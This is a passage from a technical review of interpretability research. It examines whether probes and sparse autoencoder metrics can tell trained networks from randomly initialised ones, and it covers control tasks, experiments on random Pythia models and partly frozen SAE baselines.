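Averaged over all ten tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. Wieting and Kiela admit that the comparison with SkipThought is unfair, because SkipThought used older and poorer word vectors. Picking the best of three random encoders for each task also slightly favours the random encoders.

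The second row shows why the size of a baseline matters. On question type, an untrained random projection to 4,096 numbers scores 7.3 points higher than the pooled word vectors. A researcher who compared a large trained encoder only with the 300 pooled numbers would have credited this gain to training.

These encoders all used word vectors that had already been trained on large amounts of text. The experiment shows that the benchmark depended mostly on which words a sentence contained. Training the encoder helped more on tests of word order. On detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the random projection scored 49.8 per cent, which is chance level, the echo state network 62.9 and SkipThought 69.4. However, InferSent, which was also trained, scored only 57.3, so training does not guarantee an advantage even on word order.

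Wieting and Kiela recommended comparing a new encoder with a copy of it with random weights and with a random projection of the same size. But whether a trained encoder beats a random one can depend on how many labelled examples the probe gets. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had found in 2018 that probes identified parts of speech almost as accurately from untrained LSTMs as from trained ones. When they gave the probes fewer labelled examples, the trained networks were significantly better.

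### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a different control for probes, randomizing the labels instead of the network. They worried that a probe might succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading out information the network had already computed. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognize a word can often label it correctly by memorizing that word's usual part of speech.

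Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and with similar frequencies. If "dog" draws "adverb", then it counts as an adverb in every sentence. No linguistic knowledge helps with this task, and the probe has to memorize the tag of each word separately. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

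The group applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. On its first layer, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2 per cent of the parts of speech and 71.2 per cent of the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because this larger probe also learned most of the random tags, its high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

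Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The next table shows the linear probe's results as percentages.

| Representation | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A trained network and a random one can differ even when probes reach the same accuracy on both. In part-of-speech probing, ELMo's second layer and the untrained network have almost the same accuracy, but the second layer has a lower control score, which shows that individual words are harder to recognize from it. To reach the same accuracy, the probe must therefore rely more on something else that the layer learned in training.

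Later critics accepted the need for a baseline but questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The control task is also best solved by pure memorization, which makes it quite unlike a task about language. The paper instead proposes keeping the original labels and comparing the network's representation with a deliberately simplified one.

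Another problem with selectivity is that it assumes the control score measures only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets a language model to name the part of speech by adding trained vectors to its input. The method scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. If the control score depended only on the probe, the same probe should score the same on any representation. The table above casts doubt on that, since the same linear probe scored between 65.2 and 75.7 per cent on the control task, depending on the underlying network.

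Selectivity is therefore better suited to comparing similar probes on one representation than to ranking very different methods. It is still standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for probes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that take the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Such a probe has little capacity to memorize, so the study randomizes the direction as well as the labels. It compares each result with the spread of many random draws, because the two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages. The paper describes what it takes from the older work on probes as "a discipline this subfield lacks".

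## Sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialized transformers

Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and randomly initialized networks in 2023, and a group working on board games did the same in 2024. Both groups concluded that SAEs find much more in a trained network. In January 2025, Heap and colleagues made the comparison on larger language models and found that the usual scores hardly differed between trained and random networks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three groups measured different things.

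All three studied transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding. Attention layers then move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

### A shuffled one-layer transformer

A language model's activations reflect both the text it reads and what it has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested whether their SAE latents depended on this learning or only on the text. They randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations. The shuffled network had the same weight values as the trained one and differed only in their arrangement.

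Many latents of the shuffled network were active on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers found no interpretations of them that made much sense. In the trained network, they had found latents for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

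But the median automated score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Claude, Anthropic's language model, described each latent and predicted its activity in 60 short passages. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Bricken and colleagues explain why in their appendix. They called a latent "single token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and even their weak activations were often on that same token, which makes their activity trivial to predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher, and the shuffled network's scored about as low as individual neurons.

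The choice of passages probably also helped the single-token latents. Twenty of the 60 passages showed a latent's top tokens in other contexts. These passages are no harder than the rest for a latent that is active on every "nature", but they are the hardest for one that is active on "the" only in mathematical writing, because its description has to rule them out.

The trained network also scored higher on two other tests, partly because of how they were designed. One was a human rating on a 14-point scale, but several of the points depend on whether the latent has a sensible effect on the model's output, and no latent in a shuffled network does. The other tested only the effect on output. Claude received a latent's description and 100 tokens, half made more likely by the latent and half chosen at random, and judged which ones would plausibly come next. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Median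 accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained network's latents, 53 per cent for its neurons and 50 per cent for the shuffled network, where random output weights guarantee a result near chance.

The 74 per cent figure is good evidence even without the shuffled network, because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them. If a latent that is active on Hebrew text also makes Hebrew characters more likely, that effect must come from the language model.

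Heap and colleagues later cited this study as showing that auto-interpretability scores separate random from trained one-layer transformers. That is true of the output test, but the study's appendix reports the opposite for the main score. The pattern that became widely known in 2025 had therefore already appeared in 2023.

### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to work around the lack of a list of true features. They studied two eight-layer transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The networks received only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that their activations contained the state of the board.

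The group could therefore list the properties to look for. For chess there were 768, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For Othello there were 128, one for a black disc and one for a white disc on each of the 64 squares. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer and measured two things.

The first, coverage, treats each latent as a detector. Its precision P is how often the property holds when the latent is active, and its recall R is how often the latent is active when the property holds. The two combine into

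F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For each property, the researchers took the F1 of the best latent, and they averaged these scores over all properties. The second measure, board reconstruction, uses only latents that were at least 95 per cent precise for some property in 1,000 games. The researchers used those latents to predict the pieces on the board in another 1,000 games and scored the predictions with F1. The table gives the best result for each kind of network.

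| SAE trained on | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The random network does much worse on every measure, and even its coverage scores overstate what the SAE found. If a property holds in a quarter of all positions, a latent that is always active has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4. Othello discs gradually fill the board, so their properties hold more often than those of most chess pieces, which may be why random coverage is higher for Othello. Reconstruction requires high precision, so latents like this don't raise the score, and the random network scores close to zero.

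Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the SAEs were detecting structure the networks had learned. Heap and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language. A word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so an SAE can find describable features just by recovering the sparse structure of the text. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

The choice of metric is probably at least as important. A list of moves does not explicitly show which pieces are on the board, so a latent that only detects the latest move scores low on coverage and almost zero on reconstruction. The same latent might have scored highly on auto-interpretability, since "the move Nf3" is an easy description to check. Even in the trained networks, many latents reflected surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens.

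### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
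| Noise control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

For the two re-randomized versions, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with normally distributed random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. Matching them matters because training can change the overall size of the weights, which affects how the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Step 0 is the model as EleutherAI initialized it, so its weights can differ from the trained ones in size as well as arrangement. On several measures, the re-randomized versions were closer to the trained model than step 0 was, most visibly in the size of the latents' activations in larger models.

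The noise control uses the trained model, rather than a random network, but gives it meaningless input, since the vector for a word such as "dog" is different each time the word occurs. The researchers expected its auto-interpretability scores to be at chance.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text and other documents. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations, or about 262,000 latents per layer for the largest model, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write the descriptions and make the predictions.

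### How fuzzing and detection score a latent

For example, if a latent is active on the word "vegetables", one passage in fuzzing might correctly mark "vegetables" in "five servings of vegetables per day", while another incorrectly marks "servings". The language model acting as judge has to tell them apart using the latent's description. In detection, it only has to find the passages that mention vegetables.

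Heap and colleagues summarized the judge's answers as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct passage above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose the judge rates three correct passages 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct passage has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

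The group mainly reported fuzzing scores because earlier work had found that they agree with scores from the more compute-intensive method Bricken and colleagues used, which predicts the strength of each activation. Detection gave similar results.

Both tasks are easy when a latent is active on one word, because the judge only has to look for that word. Neither task gives extra credit for latents that require more understanding of the text. These can still score well, but they are likely to be harder to describe precisely.

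### Similar scores with and without training

In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Heap and colleagues present most of these results as graphs, but they also print exact fuzzing scores for 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9b, two from each of eight layers. The table averages these scores separately for the earlier and later layers.

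| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The average over all 16 latents is 0.85 for the trained model and between 0.84 and 0.87 for the random versions. Each number in the table comes from only eight latents, so a difference of a few hundredths could easily be chance. Nevertheless, in the later layers, where one would expect the trained model to have computed the most, its latents score lower than those of all three random versions. This fits the higher median that Bricken and colleagues found for their shuffled network.

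The fully re-randomized version, in which every token has an arbitrary vector, does as well as the version that keeps the learned embeddings, with no visible difference between them. The high scores therefore don't seem to depend on the learned embeddings, even though these contain a good deal of information about what words mean.

The noise control scores at chance even though it has all the learned weights, while the fully re-randomized version scores about as well as the trained model with none of them. The relevant difference is that a token always has the same vector in the re-randomized version but not in the noise control. So the fuzzing score seems to depend much more on whether the activations still identify the token than on whether the network has learned anything.

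This also makes the noise control a very weak baseline. Heap and colleagues often describe the random versions as closer to the trained model than to the noise control, but the same would probably be true of any network that receives the actual text. Comparing the trained and random versions directly is more informative.

Heap and colleagues write that the random versions of Pythia-70m scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. One possible reason is dictionary size. At 64 latents per dimension, the SAE has about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAE could give every token its own latent.

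The group's other experiments count against this explanation. On Pythia-160m, they varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 latents per dimension, and the ordering of the versions stayed the same. On Pythia-1b, they went down to two latents per dimension, with only four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the larger ones, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar for both trained and random models.

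So the score can fail to reflect a large drop in SAE quality, as well as the absence of training. It does reflect some failures. Training SAEs for Pythia-1b on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion lowered the scores slightly in the first layers and sharply in later ones.

The reconstruction measures didn't separate trained from random models well either. Explained variance was similar for both and often far lower for the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that normally distributed noise is the hardest input to reconstruct because it has the least structure an SAE could use.

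Another common measure, loss recovered, is how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. The score runs from 0, for deleting the activations, to 1, for leaving them unchanged. The score is meaningless for a random network, which predicts badly in all three cases, so an untrained model can't serve as a control for it. Yet loss recovered is one of the few measures that depend on what the model does with its activations.

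The printed examples also raise doubts about the scoring. One latent in the fully re-randomized model is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude", with a fuzzing score of 0.95. But the five examples printed with it have nothing to do with gratitude. They share the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Unless the latent also responds to something these examples don't show, or the description belongs to another latent, the description should not have scored so well.

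### Entropy over tokens

Heap and colleagues had expected the two kinds of network to produce different latents even if the scores were alike. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the latent's strongest examples, added up its activation on each token, and divided by the total to get shares pₜ. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

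If all the activity is on "vegetables", that token's share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If half is on "funeral" and a quarter each on "grave" and "mourning", the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Activity spread evenly over eight tokens gives 3 bits. The next table shows averages of the printed entropies for the same 16 latents. These values appear to be on a different scale from the example, so they can only be compared with each other.

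| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy rises with depth only in the trained model. Its first layers look much like those of a random network, with latents for the word "black" or the fragment "intim". Its later layers have latents for words about death and mourning, the beginnings of surnames, and phrases that introduce a remark, such as "note that". In the random versions, a latent in layer 24 or 28 is still likely to be active on only one or two tokens. One that is active on "vegetables" has a score of 0.96, and another that is active on the symbol "&" has a perfect score.

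This is the clearest difference between trained and random models in the study, but high entropy alone is not enough to show that a latent responds to an abstract concept. Latents in the noise control have high entropy because they are active on many unrelated tokens.

Entropy and the fuzzing score are more informative together than separately. Heap and colleagues plotted one against the other. The noise control's latents had high entropy and low scores. In the random models, scores fell as entropy rose, so the latents that responded to many tokens were mostly hard to describe. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

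A low entropy doesn't prove that a latent is trivial, either. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A latent that is active on "the" only in mathematical text would have an entropy near 0, even though the network must use the surrounding words to compute its activation. A better measure would also check whether the latent stays inactive when its token appears in other contexts.

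### Preserved or added sparsity

An SAE needs sparse structure in the activations to work well. Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for why a random network might have this structure. The data may already be sparse, with random layers preserving the structure, or random layers may add sparse structure of their own.

The algebra behind the first explanation is short. If an input is a sparse sum of dictionary vectors, x = Dz, then a layer that multiplies it by a matrix W gives

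Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

Multiplying by W changes the dictionary from D to WD but leaves the coefficients z the same. For example, (1, 1) is 1.41 times the diagonal vector (0.71, 0.71). If W doubles the second coordinate, the input becomes (1, 2) and the diagonal vector becomes (0.71, 1.42), but the coefficient is still 1.41. An SAE trained after the layer could therefore find the same sparse code as one trained before it. This also applies when W is random, as long as W doesn't make different dictionary vectors too hard to tell apart.

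Each input vector in a language model is the embedding of one token, so z has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, which is as sparse as the code can be. The layers add their outputs to the residual stream rather than replacing its contents, so in a random network the embedding remains part of the sum. This would explain why the random versions have so many single-token latents and why learned embeddings are not necessary. But the equation is exact only for the linear parts of a network, and attention also mixes in vectors from other tokens.

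The group tested the second explanation on artificial data. They generated 10,000 inputs with 256 dimensions. Each input was a sparse sum of 512 known features, about five of them active. For comparison, they used normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance. They passed both datasets through a random two-layer MLP and trained SAEs on the data from before and after the MLP.

Before the MLP, the SAEs needed much less activity to reach a given explained variance on the sparse data than on the noise, as expected. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, so the output of a random MLP seems to have considerable sparse structure almost regardless of the input. Similarly, real word vectors from GloVe and the matching noise both became easier to reconstruct sparsely after a random MLP.

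Heap and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations, which may account for different measurements. If random layers make even noise look sparse, that could help explain the high explained variance in random transformers. But it would not produce latents that a language model can describe, because structure created from noise is unrelated to the text. The high fuzzing scores require activations that carry information about the words, which preserved token identity provides.

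### Token detectors and a change of title

If a random network mostly carries token identity forward, an SAE that finds token detectors in it has described it correctly. The problem is then with the metric, or with how researchers interpret it. The saliency maps stayed the same after researchers randomized a classifier's weights. Here the latents changed, from ones for mourning and surnames in the trained network to ones for "vegetables" and "&" in the random one, and only their average score stayed the same.

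The paper's newer title describes the evidence more accurately than its first. Korznikov and colleagues cite the first version as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which could suggest that SAEs give the appearance of meaning where there is none. For the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Heap and colleagues chose a title stating that automated metrics "do not distinguish trained and random transformers".

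Heap and colleagues write that some latents of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they argue that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found such latents. They recommend that researchers treat the common metrics as useful but insufficient, run random baselines routinely, and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

The experiments support that narrower claim well, at least for large models. They cover five model sizes, several dictionary sizes and three ways of randomizing the weights. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the result. However, the group repeated the experiments with different random seeds only on Pythia-70m, and one language model both wrote and judged all the descriptions.

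An average fuzzing score of 0.85 is not evidence that an SAE has found learned features, because an SAE trained on a random network can reach it too. The score is still somewhat useful, since a latent without an accurate description is unlikely to help anyone understand the model. But subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's doesn't measure learning either. Results from the 2023 appendix and the later layers of Pythia-6.9b suggest that the difference can be zero or negative even when the trained network has much more interesting latents.

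### Protein models

Biology has databases of labels that researchers can use much as Karvonen and colleagues used the chessboard. A protein language model processes a protein as a chain of amino acids, which serve as its tokens. *InterPLM* (2024) compares the latents of SAEs on such a model with Swiss-Prot, a database that records, for example, which parts of a protein form a particular structure or bind to another molecule.

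For a model with randomized weights, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. These latents are the protein equivalent of the "vegetables" latent. They would probably have received high auto-interpretability scores, since "active on the amino acid glycine" is easy to check. A count of Swiss-Prot concepts excludes them, so it completely separates the trained model from the random one.

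*RumiFold* (2026), which teaches a language model to predict how proteins fold, also labels latents with Swiss-Prot annotations. Its rule labelled 13.7 per cent of the latents in a trained SAE and 1.1 per cent of those in an untrained dictionary. The comparison randomizes only the dictionary, not the network, so it doesn't test what the network learned.

RumiFold receives its input from an existing protein model, ESM-C. In the same work, an SAE trained directly on this input had labels for 21.3 per cent of its latents, a higher share than the SAE trained on RumiFold's activations. The labelled latents in RumiFold may therefore reflect knowledge that was already in its input. Randomizing only RumiFold's weights could leave much of that knowledge in place, so a researcher would have to randomize ESM-C as well to find out how many of the labels depend on training at all.

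## Sparse autoencoders with their own parts left random

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE as usual. In a February 2026 paper, revised that November, Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and fixed part of the SAE at random values, much as Coates and Ng had paired random-patch dictionaries with good encoders in 2011. They also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew.

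### Known features in artificial data

For the artificial data, the researchers built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions. Each feature was active independently, and about 20 were active at once.

They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these activations. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents per input varies but averages k. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the input from the first part of its dictionary alone. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary vector pointed in nearly the same direction.

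When some features were much more frequent than others, as we would expect in language, explained variance was about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none.

An SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the features that produced it. With 3,200 vectors in only 100 dimensions, many different combinations of 20 vectors come close to any given input. Korznikov and colleagues point out that classical dictionary learning theory leads us to expect this, since the solution is not unique under weak assumptions.

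TopK's near-perfect result shows that 100 dimensions were enough for the task. It also makes BatchTopK's failure puzzling, because the designs differ only in that TopK activates 20 latents for every input and BatchTopK activates 20 on average. Part of the failure may therefore come from how particular designs train rather than from SAEs in general.

A second test supports this suspicion. The researchers trained the same designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated and hierarchical features. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest dictionary vector was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others, although all of them had an explained variance of at least 0.84. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores of 0.56 to 0.79 on the same benchmark for a group of SAEs that included the other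 three designs, trained with the benchmark's recommended settings. The two papers match vectors in different ways, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

On real activations, partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version, and the gap was as small as it was for other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of a simplified setup. But they also argue that the usual metrics do not reliably detect feature learning. If so, similar scores on those metrics can't show that TopK failed to learn features.

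### Three partly random SAEs

Researchers also call an SAE's dictionary the decoder, which explains the names of the three baselines.

| Baseline | Encoder weights W | Dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Trained | Random and fixed |
| Frozen Encoder | Random and fixed | Trained |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Trained | Trained, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction |

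The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and each SAE trained on them has 73,728 latents.

The experiments included two kinds of random vectors, one with directions drawn uniformly and one with the same covariance as the real activations. Matching the covariance raised the Frozen Decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 in a BatchTopK SAE, so the main comparisons use covariance-matched vectors for that baseline. The resulting dictionary reflects correlations in the data but lacks the finer structure that a random-patch dictionary contains. Uniform directions worked better for the other two baselines.

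### The scores, one baseline at a time

GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 200 randomly selected latents, then tested each description by using it to sort 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent. The auto-interpretability score is the model's accuracy at this sorting, so guessing gives 0.5.

For causal editing, the group used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, to edit the fact that Paris is in France, the researchers compute the latents for the token "Paris" and replace some of them, selected by a trained mask, with the values for "Tokyo". The dictionary turns the edited latents back into activations, and the language model continues from there. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still writes that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of the success rates for changing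 the target fact and preserving the others.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average. All results except the auto-interpretability scores are averages over three random seeds. The researchers plot the auto-interpretability scores but give exact averages for only two of these SAEs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
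|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | Graph only | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | Graph only | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the abstract, the baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score is from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which was significantly worse than the trained SAE at probing with one latent.

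The SAEs with a completely frozen part did much worse on reconstruction. In the JumpReLU design, the trained SAE explained 0.85 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for the Frozen Encoder and 0.58 for the Frozen Decoder. They were also worse at editing. With 160 or more active latents, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, the Frozen Decoder scored about 0.57 to 0.62, and the Frozen Encoder scored about 0.63 at the one level the researchers mention.

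An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it would never change the country but always preserve the language. Relative to that baseline, these editing scores are further apart than they look. The trained SAE in the table scores 0.22 above it, the Frozen Encoder 0.14 and the Frozen Decoder only 0.05.

The same arithmetic makes the editing scores for the other two layers nearly worthless as a comparison, because the baselines nearly match the trained SAEs only where none of them edits well. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.53, and one Frozen Decoder scored 0.485 even though it had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance.

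The sparse probing results are better evidence for the paper's argument. With one latent, the Frozen Decoder scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE in the table, and the two practically tied at 0.70 in the JumpReLU design. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. With five latents, the gap was larger, and even the best baseline in each setting scored 3.0 to 7.9 per cent below the trained SAE.

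Each metric had 30 comparisons across all layers, designs and ways of drawing the random vectors. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

Some latents in the frozen baselines also had sensible descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Even in the Frozen Encoder, about 30 per cent of the latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7. With 160 of 73,728 latents active per token, the average latent is active on only the 0.2 per cent or so of tokens that lie furthest along its random direction. If the language model places related words close together, these tokens will often be related, which may help explain the scores.

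### Scores that don't depend on the dictionary

Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks helps explain why using a random dictionary lowers scores so little on some metrics. Chanin made two damaged versions of a published SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one, each latent keeps its encoder weights but gets another latent's dictionary vector. In the other, the encoder and dictionary are both random, with a threshold that keeps the number of active latents about the same.

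| SAE | Probing, five latents | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, dictionary shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the dictionary doesn't change probing or auto-interpretability scores, because both use only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. The Frozen Decoder's good scores on these metrics therefore show only that its encoder can learn useful activation patterns while the dictionary stays random.

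The Frozen Encoder is the fairer baseline for these metrics, and it did worse. With five latents it reached 0.73, close to the 0.74 of Chanin's fully random SAE, as expected if the encoder alone determines the score. The fully random SAE scores clearly below the trained one on every metric in the table, but 0.74 is still two thirds of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score. Chanin warns that someone who saw only this number might mistake random projections for a weak but meaningful SAE.

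Causal editing does depend on the dictionary, because the edited latents have to be decoded back into activations. The shuffled and random versions both fall to 0.29, below the score with no edit, so they must change facts that the edit should preserve. The partly frozen SAEs avoid this drop because their trained half has adapted to the random half.

### How far a soft-frozen vector can turn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest to the trained SAE on most metrics, so how to interpret the results depends heavily on how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues describe its vectors as nearly fixed, and calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any vector could turn all the way to a given feature direction.

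That is correct for exact alignment, but a vector can go a long way towards a feature without reaching it. The following calculation is not in the paper. Let d₀ be a vector's starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its cosine with d₀ is 0.8, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with u is 0.6. So every soft-frozen vector can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to its start.

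In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, and even the closest of 73,728 random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. If that closest vector turns toward the feature as far as the constraint permits, the cosine rises to 0.67, which is far above the random level and within the range that Chanin's fully trained SAEs reached on artificial data.

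The group also tried stricter limits. The next table shows those results alongside the Frozen Decoder with uniform random directions, which amounts to a limit of 1, and the trained SAE, which has no limit. All are BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma. The second column extends the calculation above.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest possible cosine with an orthogonal feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
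|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the limits from 0.80 to 0.95 and note that probing and editing scores hardly change, which they take as a sign that these metrics are insensitive. However, compared with the fixed dictionary in the first row, letting the vectors turn by at most 18 degrees, the angle for a cosine of 0.95, raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. It also provides about 60 per cent of the improvement in explained variance between a fixed dictionary and a fully trained one.

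Small turns can matter this much because the sum of many vectors can be much closer to a direction than any one of them is. Suppose 160 active vectors have unrelated starting directions, equal coefficients and a cosine of 0.31 with the same direction u. Their components along u add up to 160 × 0.31, or about 50. Their components perpendicular to u mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.95 × √160, or 12. The sum therefore has a cosine of 0.97 with u.

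So the Soft-Frozen Decoder is better described as an SAE with limited learning than as a random baseline. Its scores are evidence that an SAE can get a good editing score even if its dictionary vectors don't each match a feature closely, but not that the dictionary doesn't need to learn.

Korznikov and colleagues address the objection that SAE latents might be meaningful as groups. They answer that the main uses of SAEs, such as labelling a latent or steering with it, treat latents one at a time. They also cite the five-latent probing results, where trained SAEs had only a modest lead. But probing doesn't use the dictionary, so it can't test whether training has made groups of dictionary vectors meaningful together.

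### The lazy training hypothesis

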